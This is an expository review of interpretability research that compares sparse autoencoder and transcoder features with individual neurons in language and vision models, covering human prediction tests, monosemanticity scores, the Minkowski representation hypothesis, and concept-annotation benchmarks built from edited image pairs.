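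A small circuit can still be hard to understand, since all 200 neurons could be polysemantic. Arora and colleagues therefore also examined how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 important neurons for this question, selected 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups. Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made it name the capital of another state. This result is less general because the team selected the 23 neurons by hand. They also say that full circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

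In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied 13 transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that learn to reproduce what an MLP computes. They found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. They call a feature a neuron feature if the direction it reads and the direction it writes both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron.

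In the late layers of Gemma models, neuron features made up 6% to 37% of the dictionary, depending on the model's size, but 58% to 83% of all activations. They were also more reproducible than other entries. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders from different starting weights, most of the entries shared by both were neuron features, except in the largest dictionaries. In a dictionary with a million entries, only about 22,000 reappeared in the other dictionary in its pair.

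Another test compared the Jacobians of a transcoder and the MLP it imitated. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The two Jacobians had a similarity of about 0.3. The transcoder's neuron features alone scored the same, while all its other entries together scored only 0.05. So the other entries help rebuild the MLP's output but reveal little about how the MLP responds to small changes in its input.

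Neurons did not win every comparison:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Preserving the model's predictions | Neurons better, after training a linear correction |
| Rebuilding the MLP's output | Transcoders better |
| Consistent theme in the strongest activations | About equal |
| Consistent theme across all activations | Transcoders better |
| Firing most strongly on a given two-word phrase | Transcoders 75.6%, neurons close to 0% |

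Without the correction in the first row, the selected neurons did badly on both of the first two tests. The last row is the clearest case for dictionaries, because a transcoder can give a rare phrase its own entry. In another example, the model represented "red" with three polysemantic neurons, while the transcoder combined a few neurons at a time into features that responded only to "red". Shabalin and Piotrowski aren't sure whether the model itself uses such features.

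The share of neuron features also depends on how training starts. When the team started a transcoder's encoder at neuron directions, 92% of its entries had an encoder similarity above 0.5 to a neuron after training, compared with 11% after a random start. Both versions reached the same loss. A low share of neuron features is therefore weak evidence against neurons, and a high share isn't conclusive either.

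An earlier result seems to contradict these studies. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with about a million entries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a large language model. They compared a random sample of its features with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. They also had another language model describe 100 random features and 100 random neurons and predict their activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the features.

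Three differences can partly reconcile these findings. The 82% figure gives every dictionary entry equal weight, but neuron features are a minority of entries that are active unusually often. The SAE also reconstructs a residual stream that combines the output of many layers, so copying individual neurons is less useful for it than for a transcoder trained on one MLP. Random neurons may also look worse when weak activations count as much as strong ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend that comparisons keep only each layer's strongest activations and treat a neuron's positive and negative values as separate units. Nobody has shown that these differences explain the whole gap, but whether features are more interpretable than neurons depends on which neurons, activations and dictionary one compares.

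There seems to be no equivalent test for vision. The closest is in *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), which aims to compare vision transformers before and after some of their weights are removed. For each image class, it selects 50 neurons from the last MLP and 50 features from an SAE trained on the class token. It scores both sets on how well they distinguish the class from others and how many classes they respond to. But it chooses the neurons by their effect on the class score and the SAE features by their average activation. A fair comparison would rank both in the same way and count how many of each are needed to preserve a label such as "car".

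The result for language models might not hold for vision networks. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two values computed from its input, may favour small circuits, but the MLPs in a standard vision transformer such as ViT-Base have no gates. The result also provides little evidence about whether neurons are a good choice in convolutional networks such as InceptionV1.

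### Regions instead of directions

A neuron is a special case of a direction, so everyone in the dispute so far assumes that features are directions. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) began with the same assumption in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. They trained an SAE with 32,000 entries on DINOv2, allowing an average of eight active entries per token (a patch, or an extra vector such as the class token). To make the dictionary more stable, they required every direction to be an average of real activation vectors. The dictionary explained more than 88% of the variance, and some entries behaved unexpectedly, such as those active everywhere except on the object.

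Several findings didn't fit the idea of sparse, nearly independent directions. Three entries were active throughout the dataset and indicated whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom. The directions overlapped more than random ones would, and some pairs, such as those for white and black shirts, were almost exact opposites. Within a single image, the patch vectors formed a smooth, low-dimensional set, even after the team removed position information.

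The dictionary's directions were also spread over many coordinates, but these belong to the residual stream, so this isn't evidence against using MLP neurons.

To explain these findings, Fel and colleagues propose that each token is a sum of mixtures. Each mixture is a weighted average of a few landmarks, which they call archetypes, with no negative weights. The possible mixtures of a set of landmarks form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Two landmarks give a line segment, and three give a triangle.

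Suppose that one set of landmarks describes the kind of vehicle and another describes position:

car = (4, 0), van = (6, 0)

left = (0, 1), right = (0, 3)

A patch that is three-quarters car and one-quarter van, halfway across the image, has the vector

0.75 × (4, 0) + 0.25 × (6, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) + 0.5 × (0, 3) = (4.5, 2).

Adding every possible mixture of vehicles to every possible position gives a rectangle with corners at (4, 1), (4, 3), (6, 1) and (6, 3), called the Minkowski sum of the two segments. Under the Minkowski representation hypothesis, a layer's activation vectors form such a sum, with many sets of landmarks but only a few sets in use for any one token.

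Steering should affect landmarks and directions differently. If "van" is a direction pointing right, moving from (6, 2) to (8, 2) makes the patch even more van-like, but if "van" is a landmark, the patch is already entirely van at (6, 2), and (8, 2) lies outside the region that the network uses. According to Fel and colleagues, this could explain why steering often stops working when researchers push it too far. However, steering could also fail if concepts are directions, because it can produce vectors that don't normally occur in the network.

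### The argument from attention heads

The theoretical case for regions comes from how attention works. A head's attention weights are positive and add up to one, so its output always lies in the convex region between the vectors it mixes. The layer then adds the outputs of its heads, so their sum lies in the Minkowski sum of those regions. If one head mixed (4, 0) and (6, 0) while another mixed (0, 1) and (0, 3), their combined output would lie in the rectangle from the example.

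The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't establish the full hypothesis. The vectors that a head averages come from the image, so they change from one image to the next, whereas "car" and "van" should be landmarks that many images share. The argument would also apply to a transformer with random weights, so it can't show that the corners mean anything. A layer's final activation vectors also include the residual stream from earlier layers and the output of the MLP, neither of which has to be a mixture of this kind.

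DINOv2's training gives a more specific reason to expect landmarks. It compares images and patches with learned prototypes, using one set of 128,000 for images and another of the same size for patches. If the prototypes cause this geometry, networks trained in other ways may not have it.

### What the measurements leave open

Fel and colleagues looked for signs of regions in the last layer of DINOv2 and reported three. They call these signs "compatible evidence, not proof", and each has another possible explanation.

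A straight line from one token's vector to another's soon left the area occupied by real tokens. Paths that went from neighbour to neighbour stayed close to real tokens, but this was almost guaranteed because the paths were made of neighbouring tokens. The straight-line result is hard to reconcile with a single Minkowski sum of convex regions, since that sum is itself convex and would contain any line between two of its points. The hypothesis can accommodate the result because different tokens may use different sets of landmarks. But the same result would be expected with sparse directions, since a point halfway between a car and a dog would have the active entries of both.

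The team then tried to rebuild every token in an image as a mixture of a few landmarks. With only ten landmarks per image, the error was lower than the SAE's, an impressive result under that constraint. This confirms that the tokens of one image occupy a small region. But it is not a fair test of the hypotheses, because the method chose new landmarks for each image while the SAE had to use one dictionary for all of them.

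Finally, the landmarks fell into groups that tended to be active together, as the hypothesis predicts. The SAE's entries had not grouped as clearly. But features of any kind could form groups if they tend to occur in the same scenes, so the grouping doesn't show that each group is a separate convex region.

Even if the hypothesis is correct, one layer's activation vectors may not be enough to identify the landmarks. The rectangle in the example could come from two vehicles and two positions, or from a single set of four landmarks: car on the left, car on the right, van on the left and van on the right. The point (5, 2) could be an equal mixture of the first and last of these, or of the middle two. Fel and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is general, and suggest using attention weights and earlier layers' activations to resolve it.

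## Whether people understand dictionary features better than neurons

A network's units help to explain object recognition only if people can work out what the units respond to. The main argument for feature dictionaries is that their features are easier to understand than neurons. To test this, researchers have asked people to predict which images will activate a unit, asked them whether they can see a pattern, computed how similar the unit's top-activating images are, and tested the unit on drawings. These methods measure slightly different things.

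### A prediction test for neurons

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel ran the most demanding test with people in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), extending a task that Judy Borowski and others had developed. A participant sees nine images that activate a neuron strongly and nine that activate it weakly. The participant then sees two more photographs, one from each end of the neuron's range, and picks the one that activates it more. For example, someone who has worked out that the neuron detects wheels will choose a bicycle over a lake. Guessing gives 50% correct answers. Participants don't have to describe what they see, so the test also works for features that are hard to put into words.

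The team tested 767 neurons from nine networks, and 30 people judged each one. They discarded the answers of participants who failed obvious check questions or answered too quickly, which left about 76,000 of more than 130,000 responses. They chose the networks to allow several comparisons:

| What varies | Networks |
|---|---|
| Size | From GoogLeNet (6.8 million weights) to ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network (89 million) |
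| Training data | ResNet-50 and ViT-Base trained on 1 million ImageNet photographs, and CLIP versions trained on 400 million images |
| Design | Deeper or wider convolutional networks, and vision transformers |
| Robustness | An ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained to resist adversarial examples |

The superposition hypothesis gives a reason to expect clearer neurons in larger networks, because with more neurons, fewer features have to share each one. But participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network, and most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. Participants did slightly worse on ConvNeXt and ViT-Base than on GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. This doesn't refute the superposition hypothesis, because a larger network may also represent more features, with as many sharing each neuron as before. The study also didn't test very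 large networks. Zimmermann and colleagues thought it unlikely that these would change the result, but the largest version of DINOv2 has more than ten times as many weights as the largest network they tested.

They also checked whether rarely active neurons are easier to understand, and found no meaningful relationship. This matters for dictionaries because training makes their entries rarely active. Sparsity alone doesn't seem to make a unit easier to understand, at least within the range of sparsity found in ordinary neurons.

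Participants scored 80% with the easiest possible candidate photographs, two taken from the extremes of the whole ImageNet collection. The team therefore repeated the test with less extreme candidates on two networks, a ResNet-50 and its CLIP version. They kept the 18 reference images but took the candidates from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the neuron's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile. When participants saw optimised images instead of photographs as references, accuracy fell almost to chance.

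The 99th percentile is still a high activation, but in a collection of a million photographs, 10,000 images activate the neuron more strongly, and the participant has seen only nine of them. People who seem to understand a neuron may therefore recognise only its most extreme images. The neurons that scored best in the easy version did not reliably score well in the harder one.

The harder test could be unfair if the less extreme images activate a neuron for a different reason. Zimmermann and colleagues checked for this and found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top. This only partly answers the objection, because a neuron that responds strongly to cars and moderately to cats could also have a smooth distribution if the two ranges overlap. In that case, a low score on the harder test would be accurate, because the participant would have understood only the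 response to cars.

The study covered only neurons, so it provides a baseline for dictionary features and not a comparison with them.

### An automatic index

Tests with people are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 neurons would cost about $25,000, and a single dictionary can have far more entries than that. Klindt and colleagues replaced the participants with a calculation. Their interpretability index for a direction u is

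II(u) = average of sim(xⱼ, xₖ),

taken over all pairs of the five images that activate u most. For sim, they mainly used LPIPS, a measure that runs two images through a network such as AlexNet and compares the resulting activations. LPIPS measures distance, so the index is negative, and values closer to zero mean more similar images.

To check LPIPS against human judgments, Klindt and colleagues used it to simulate a participant in the prediction test. For each of the two candidate photographs, the simulated participant found the most similar image among the nine that activate the neuron strongly, and chose the candidate with the closer match. They compared these choices with the answers people had given for neurons in a ResNet-50, measuring agreement by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The AUC reached 0.71 in the early layers. Agreement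 was worse in later layers, so they restricted the rest of the analysis to an early layer.

This agreement is moderate, and it concerns the similarity measure more than the index. The human answers were also only about neurons, so the check can't show whether the index is equally accurate for other directions.

They then applied the index to 256 neurons in an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs. Directions from K-means scored −0.0159 on average, compared with −0.0188 for the best SAE, and both did better than the neurons. K-means also did better than three other standard methods for finding directions, including matrix factorisation.

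This measure favours K-means, which groups images with similar activation vectors. In an early layer, those images tend to look alike. Two photographs can activate the same SAE entry and differ in everything else. If a wheel entry had a bicycle, a lorry and a pram among its top five images, it would score worse than a cluster of nearly identical blue skies, even though it would tell us more about how a network recognises vehicles. The SAE was also a simple early design. Klindt and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over all positions in the image and trained the SAE on the resulting 50,000 vectors, far fewer than the InceptionV1 SAEs were trained on.

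Klindt and colleagues ran the simulated test with three measures of image similarity: average colour, LPIPS and whether two images had the same class label. The K-means directions did better than neurons on all three, including when the candidates came from the middle of the activation range. The advantage was largest for colour and smallest for labels, so the test is stronger evidence of an advantage for simple visual properties than for object parts.

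People already understood dictionary features better than neurons in an untrained copy of the network, so some of the advantage must come from the photographs and the way K-means groups them. Training shifted the units' responses from colour towards class labels.

A further experiment with pairs of neurons suggests that many neurons don't need replacing. For each pair, the team added the two neurons' activations, after putting them on the same scale, and computed

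gain = II(sum) − the higher of the two separate scores.

Most sums of two neurons were harder to interpret than the clearer neuron alone, but a fair number were easier. Adding another neuron helped least when the first already had a high score. Combining neurons seems to help mainly when the individual neurons are hard to interpret.

Klindt and colleagues also ran the analysis on recordings of single neurons in macaque visual cortex and on scans of people looking at photographs. Clusters of activity again scored higher than individual units. From one of the macaque datasets, the original researchers had concluded that single neurons encode meaningful properties of faces. The new result challenges that conclusion, though it relies on the same automatic measures as the ResNet result.

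### Examples from InceptionV1

Researchers can draw curves to specification, so they can test how features respond to curves without relying on whether photographs look alike. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* tested the features of an SAE with drawings like those from the study of curve neurons in layer 3b. Some features closely matched known curve neurons. Others responded most strongly to orientations between those the neurons preferred, so in this case the dictionary clearly added to what the neurons showed.

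The paper also describes features for things other than curves. The original researchers had tried and failed to classify neuron 44 in the second convolution. The SAE divided it into features for brightness gradients in different orientations, colour contrast and more complex patterns of stripes. Neuron 376 in layer 3b responds to boundaries, most strongly to those with fur on one side. The SAE produced one feature for boundaries in general and another for boundaries with fur. The paper shows images from ten evenly spaced ranges of activation for its features, so readers can check whether the pattern also holds for weak activations.

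The two curves in neuron 359, a double-curve neuron, separated more cleanly as the L1 penalty rose, as one would expect if the neuron combines two features. But this also means that the penalty partly determines what the dictionary contains. The larger penalty looked right because people already had a good idea of what curve detectors should be like. Without a similar idea of what a neuron such as 44 should detect, they would not have known when to stop raising the penalty.

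Dictionary features can also combine neurons from different branches of a layer, which researchers might never think to examine together. Such combinations were common in layer 3b. In a preliminary test on layer 5b, only a small fraction of features were concentrated in the branch with 5 × 5 windows.

The paper describes itself as a very early report and its results as examples. It says they probably represent a general trend but doesn't try to show this systematically. It doesn't report how many features are clear, and nobody rated features and neurons without knowing which were which.

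Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, extended this work to layers 4a to 4e, where polysemantic neurons are a greater obstacle. He trained TopK SAEs with 16 times as many entries as neurons and 32 active entries per vector. In 4b, he found features for animals in particular poses or parts of the picture, such as facing left or standing on the right. Layer 4c had both these and more general animal features, while 4d and 4e had features for particular species. Colour features in 4d tended to rely on neurons from a branch with 1 × 1 windows. This is plausible because such a window covers only one position and can't detect shapes within the layer.

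These features are easier to describe than many of the neurons in the same layers, but the paper again gives examples and no test with people. Bozoukov trained on the ten positions in each photograph with the largest activation vectors, which saves time but favours whatever the network responds to most. The paper also concentrates on animals. In layer 4d, the network spreads its car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs, so searching that layer for a feature that responds only to cars would be a good test of whether dictionaries can undo this kind of mixing.

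### A monosemanticity score for CLIP

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, developed a score that takes account of all images and not only the top few. They use it mainly on CLIP, in three steps:

1. Rescale the unit's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Call the result for image n aₙ.
2. Run every image through a separate network, usually DINOv2, and compute the cosine similarity sₙₘ of the vectors for each pair of images.
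3. Average the similarities, giving each pair a weight of aₙaₘ.

The monosemanticity score is therefore

MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ,

where both sums run over all pairs of different images. Suppose there are only three images, two of parrots and one of a ruler. The parrots have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler. With invented activations:

| Unit | Parrot 1 | Parrot 2 | Ruler | Score |
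|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrots only | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| One parrot and the ruler | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| All three | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | (0.72 + 0.05 + 0.04) / 1.7 = 0.48 |

To check the score against human judgment, Pach and colleagues showed people pairs of image sets and asked which set was more focused on a single thing. They collected three answers to each of 1,000 questions from a total of 71 people. The majority chose the set with the higher score 82.8% of the time, a figure that assumes score differences of every size are equally common. Agreement was 56.6% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and 100% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. The score can therefore distinguish a very coherent set of images from a very mixed one, but it does little better than chance when two units have similar scores.

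By this measure, the SAEs' advantage is enormous. The table gives the highest score of any unit, using dictionaries with exactly as many entries as there are neurons:

| CLIP layer | Best neuron | Best BatchTopK feature | Best Matryoshka feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 17 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 22 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Last | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.82 |

In dictionaries 64 times as large, the best feature scored 1.00 in every layer. The best unit's score is weak evidence of how the typical unit scores, so Pach and colleagues also plotted the scores of all units in the last layer. In the Matryoshka dictionary with as many entries as neurons, about 90% of the features scored higher than the neurons. The overall distribution of scores improved as the dictionary grew to four times as many entries as neurons and then got worse, although the number of high-scoring features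 kept growing.

It is odd that the best of all the neurons in a layer should score only 0.01, and the formula suggests an explanation. These neurons are coordinates of the class token's vector in the residual stream, which can be positive or negative. Rescaling them from 0 to 1 puts ordinary values somewhere in the middle, so every image gets a substantial weight. Suppose that ten koala photographs out of 1,000 images have an activation of 1 and the rest have 0.5. Let the koalas have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and let all other pairs have a similarity of 0. Then:

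| Pairs | Number | Weight | Weight × similarity, added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two koalas | 45 | 1 | 40.5 |
| Koala and other image | 9,900 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two other images | 489,555 | 0.25 | 0 |

The weights add up to about 127,000, so the score is 40.5/127,000, or 0.0003. An SAE feature that activated only on the same ten koala images would score 0.9. The two units have the same top-activating images, but by this score the SAE feature is almost perfectly monosemantic and the other unit has no theme.

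The score measures sparsity as well as the coherence of a unit's images, and SAEs are designed to be sparse. One could defend rewarding sparsity, because a unit that is half active on everything is harder to use than one that is active only when the image contains a koala. But a fairer comparison would set a neuron's weak activations to zero and treat its strong positive and strong negative values as separate units before computing the score. SAEs might still score higher, but probably by less. Researchers have also found that the score barely distinguishes trained dictionaries from random ones.

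High scores can also come with worse reconstruction. With one active entry per image, the Matryoshka SAE's features were the most monosemantic overall, but the SAE explained only 31.3% of the variance in the activation vectors, compared with 66.8% with 20 active entries and 74.9% with 50. A dictionary made only of clear features could leave out much of what the network represents.

The study compared SAEs only with each other and with neurons. K-means did well on the interpretability index, so it would be useful to know how simple clusters score on this measure.

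### Blind ratings in vision transformers

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) compares dictionary features with neurons by having people rate both. The team trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of three vision transformers: CLIP, DINOv2 and one trained to classify ImageNet photographs. For each layer, they drew 640 units at random from the features and the neurons. Raters saw images for each unit without knowing whether it was a feature or a neuron. They answered yes (1 point), maybe (0.5) or no (0) to whether it was interpretable, and wrote a brief explanation.

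The researchers rated the units themselves, which could have introduced bias even without labels, so they also recruited 16 students with no expertise in the field. Each student followed the same procedure for about two hours. Both groups rated the features as significantly more interpretable than the neurons in every layer. This is the most direct support for dictionary features among these studies, because people made the judgments and the units came from the whole network.

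Units in the early and late layers were generally clearer than those in the middle. Some middle-layer features, such as those for the narrow space between two objects or the vanishing point where lines in a picture converge, took a lot of effort to recognise. A rater who answers "no" may therefore be looking at a feature that is consistent but hard to notice or name. The prediction test could help, since it doesn't require a description.

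The result also depended on what the raters saw. In early layers, a feature is often active on just one patch of an image, and a whole photograph doesn't show which one. The raters therefore saw the patches that activated each feature most, along with information about image classes. One feature in the first layer detects L-shaped corners only when the corner fits inside a single patch, not when it is split across several. This would be almost impossible to discover from whole photographs.

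The team also annotated 6,600 features by hand, 200 per layer in each network. They found colours and lines in early layers and more objects in later ones, as in convolutional networks. One middle-layer feature responds to the foreheads of many different animals. But their categories included "polysemantic" and "uninterpretable", so an SAE doesn't make every unit clear.

The choice of neurons limits what the blind test can show. The SAEs decomposed vectors from the residual stream, and the neurons in the comparison appear to be that stream's coordinates, which have no special role in the network. The studies differ on this point:

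| Study | Neurons | Does a function act on each one separately? | Who or what judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klindt and colleagues | Channels in an early layer of ResNet-50 | Yes | Automatic index |
| *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* | Channels in InceptionV1 | Yes | Author's inspection, drawings |
| Pach and colleagues | Coordinates of CLIP's class token | No | Automatic score, checked with people |
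| *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* | Apparently coordinates of the residual stream | No | Blind raters |

The two studies with human judgments compared SAE features with the weaker kind of neuron, while the two that used the stronger kind had no human raters. Zimmermann and colleagues took their vision transformer neurons from the MLPs, and people understood these about as well as neurons in convolutional networks, at least in the easy version of the test. A blind comparison between SAE features and MLP neurons would therefore be more informative. The result could well be closer, as happened in language models once researchers chose the neurons more carefully.

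### What top-activating images hide

All of these studies rely to some extent on images that activate a unit strongly. The harder version of the prediction test shows why this is risky for neurons, and there is no obvious reason why dictionary features would avoid the same problem. An SAE feature may be inactive on most images and still have thousands of weak activations that nobody examines. Sampling images from the whole range of activations, as *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* does, is an easy improvement.

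Looking at weak activations still can't reveal where a unit should have responded but didn't, as when feature absorption stops a "dog" entry from responding to huskies. To find this gap, a researcher has to start from photographs of dogs and check which ones leave the entry inactive. The usual form of the prediction test would probably miss it too, since it is unlikely to include a husky as the weakly activating candidate.

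Measures of image similarity have a different problem because they compare whole photographs. A unit that responds to wheels will have top-activating images of bicycles, lorries and prams, and DINOv2 may give these images low similarity scores. The ball neuron in layer 5a of InceptionV1 could also get a low score, because a tennis ball and a basketball look different. These scores therefore favour units for whole objects and familiar scenes over units for parts, although an explanation of object recognition needs parts. Cropping each image to the region that activates the unit, as Dreyer and colleagues did when splitting neurons, would help with the wheels but not with the balls.

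High similarity among the images that activate a unit can make the unit harder to understand. One of the highest-scoring examples from Pach and colleagues is a unit that responds to close-up photographs of koalas. Besides the animal, these photographs share grey fur, round ears and a large dark nose. The unit could be detecting any of these, and more photographs of the same kind won't show which. The images for a curve detector are more informative because they vary. When clocks, plates and archways all activate a neuron, and the only thing they share is a curve in one orientation, most other explanations can be ruled out.

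A person can therefore agree that the images belong together without knowing what the unit detects. One way to find out is to change one property of an image at a time and predict the unit's response, as the researchers did with drawn curves. For the koala unit, one could show the network a koala with its ears covered, or a different grey animal in the same pose. Without such tests, "koala" is only a reasonable guess at the unit's meaning.

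Another check is to activate a feature artificially and see whether the effect matches its label. Pach and colleagues inserted an SAE into the image network of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images in text. They raised one feature at a time and gave the model unrelated tasks, such as inventing a holiday. Another language model then judged whether the answer included the concept from the feature's top images. Across 100 features, the concept appeared in 48.7% of answers. This is much more often than one would expect if the labels were meaningless, because the tasks gave the model no particular reason to mention concepts such as pencils or parrots.

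A feature whose top-activating images show golden retrievers could make LLaVA write about dogs of any kind, and some features had no clear effect. The golden retriever feature might respond to something broader than its images suggest, or it might be specific to the breed while LLaVA's language model doesn't distinguish the breed well. Pach and colleagues favour the second explanation, but the top-activating images would look the same in both cases.

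## Whether dictionary features reflect the network or the method

A feature with coherent top-activating images may still come from the method rather than the network. Klindt and colleagues' clusters looked clearer than neurons even in an untrained network. Dictionary learning also favors sparse solutions, so it can produce a "car" feature for a network that represents only wheels and windows.

To check whether dictionary features reflect the network or the method, researchers can change an image in a known way and see whether the right features respond, edit a feature and see what happens to the network's output, or retrain the dictionary and see whether the same features come back.

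### Matching features to labelled attributes

Knowing which features should respond requires labelled images. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used two existing human-labelled datasets in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. CUB contains photographs of 200 bird species, with labels for 312 attributes such as a striped breast or a cone-shaped bill. COCO contains everyday scenes, with labels for 80 kinds of object. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, with 128 to 4,096 entries, on the class token's final vector in CLIP and in a small version of DINOv2.

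They count an entry as active on an image if its activation is above zero, and compare this with the label. Precision is the share of the entry's active images that have the attribute, and recall is the share of images with the attribute on which the entry is active. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

One-to-one matching assigns each attribute the entry with the highest F1. This can be too strict, because feature splitting may divide an attribute among several entries. Klotz and colleagues therefore also match attributes to small groups, where a group counts as active if any of its entries is. They add entries one at a time, each time choosing the one that best covers the images the group has missed so far, and stop when F1 no longer improves. Suppose that 20 out of 100 birds have a striped breast, and that entries A and B are never active on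 the same photograph:

| Entries | Active on | Of these, striped | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| B | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| C | 30 | 20 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| A or B | 20 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

One-to-one matching selects C. The recommended group method weights precision more heavily when selecting an entry, so it starts with A and then adds B. It stops there because adding C would lower F1 to 0.80 at best.

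A larger dictionary has more candidate entries, so it will produce more good matches by chance. To correct for this, the team subtracted the score that an untrained SAE gets with the same matching procedure. After this correction, groups of up to three entries still matched the attributes better than single entries did in all four types of SAE. When the team allowed groups of up to 20 entries in one of the bird dictionaries, half of the attributes needed no more than five.

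### Image pairs with one difference

An entry can match an attribute because it responds to something that often appears with that attribute. For example, Klotz and colleagues found an entry that matched "sports ball", but its top four images were all tennis scenes, and not all of them showed a ball. The entry may respond to tennis courts or players. Removing only the ball from a photograph and checking whether the entry still responds would help settle this.

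The team made such pairs with FLUX.2, an image-editing model. In synCUB, each of 2,933 pairs shows the same bird before and after a change to one attribute. FLUX.2 also received a second photograph as a reference for the new attribute. In synCOCO, each of 2,534 pairs shows a scene with and without one kind of object. The team only removed objects from scenes, because adding a car to a dining room, for instance, would create an image unlike any the network normally receives.

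The team checked every synCOCO pair by hand for image-editing errors and rejected many, mostly because part of the object remained. For synCUB, they checked only the pairs that an automatic classifier had flagged. They later rejected 10.7% of a sample of unflagged pairs, so roughly one bird pair in ten may contain a faulty edit.

The score for these pairs, called TAPAScore, checks whether the matched groups switch on and off as they should. A group's state is 1 if any of its entries is active and 0 if none is. For each pair,

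change = state after the edit − state before the edit,

and over all pairs,

TAPAScore = average change for added attributes − average change for removed attributes.

Take a bird whose breast changes from solid to striped. Suppose that entries A and B match "striped" and entry D matches "solid":

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | A off, B off: 0 | A on, B off: 1 | +1 |
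| Solid | D on: 1 | D off: 0 | −1 |

This pair contributes 1 − (−1) = 2, the highest possible value. If B had already been active in the original photograph, perhaps because of stripes on the wings, the striped group would have stayed at 1 and the pair would have contributed 0 − (−1) = 1. If D had also stayed active, the pair would have contributed 0. In synCOCO, nothing is added, so the maximum is 1.

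### What the pairs revealed

Any useful measure of dictionary quality should score a trained SAE higher than a random one. Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations. TAPAScore fell almost to zero for both controls, and the matching scores also dropped clearly. Pach and colleagues' monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a unit are, barely differed between the trained SAEs and the controls on either collection. Another measure, which checks whether images keep the same neighbours after encoding, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

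The monosemanticity score failed when Klotz and colleagues averaged it over all of a dictionary's entries, and they acknowledge that its designers didn't intend it to grade a whole dictionary. Its agreement with human judges suggests that it may still help rank features within one dictionary. But a high average isn't evidence that the dictionary has learned anything from the network.

Every type of trained SAE matched the attributes much less well than linear probes did. The team trained one probe for each attribute, a classifier that uses labels to find the best weighted sum of the network's original activations. The labels gave the probes an advantage, but their success shows that the activation vectors contained information that the dictionaries didn't isolate in one entry or a few.

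Some failures involved where a property appeared. The group matched to orange upperparts also responded to birds with orange underparts, so it seems to detect orange plumage anywhere on the bird. For purple underparts, which are rare in CUB, none of the top four images had the attribute.

Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded worse to the edited images. The results for CLIP were:

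| SAE | Birds | Scenes |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | Matching improved up to 2,048 entries, but the response peaked early and fell sharply | Matching improved and levelled off, while the response fell in large dictionaries |
| BatchTopK | Both peaked at moderate sizes | Same as TopK |
| JumpReLU | Matching improved up to 4,096 entries, with a fairly stable response | Response fell only at 4,096 entries |
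| Matryoshka | Both peaked at moderate sizes | Response improved up to 2,048 entries but was lower overall than for other types |

On the birds, matching peaked at 512 entries for BatchTopK and 256 for Matryoshka. Both sizes are smaller than the number of coordinates in CLIP's vectors, so these dictionaries did best with fewer features than neurons. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes.

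That advice may not apply to dictionaries trained on much more data. CUB has only about 6,000 training photographs, each providing one vector, whereas the InceptionV1 dictionaries were trained on billions of vectors. Klotz and colleagues suspect overfitting on CUB, where the BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries reconstructed new images worse as they grew. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because on COCO the larger dictionaries reconstructed new images better, yet most still responded worse to the edits. The network also matters, since the decline was milder with DINOv2, and the Matryoshka SAE's response on birds was best at the largest sizes.

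Klotz and colleagues also checked the groups matched to attributes that an edit should not have changed. These switched on or off in 12% of cases in synCOCO and 21% in synCUB. They call these rates low, but 21% is high for reading a bird's attributes from its active features. Faulty edits probably account for some of these changes.

### The missing comparison with neurons

Klotz and colleagues found that trained SAEs are better than random ones and worse than supervised probes. They didn't include raw neurons as a baseline, so their results don't show whether trained SAEs are better than the units already in the network. The same procedure could easily include neurons, with a threshold above zero to decide when each one counts as active.

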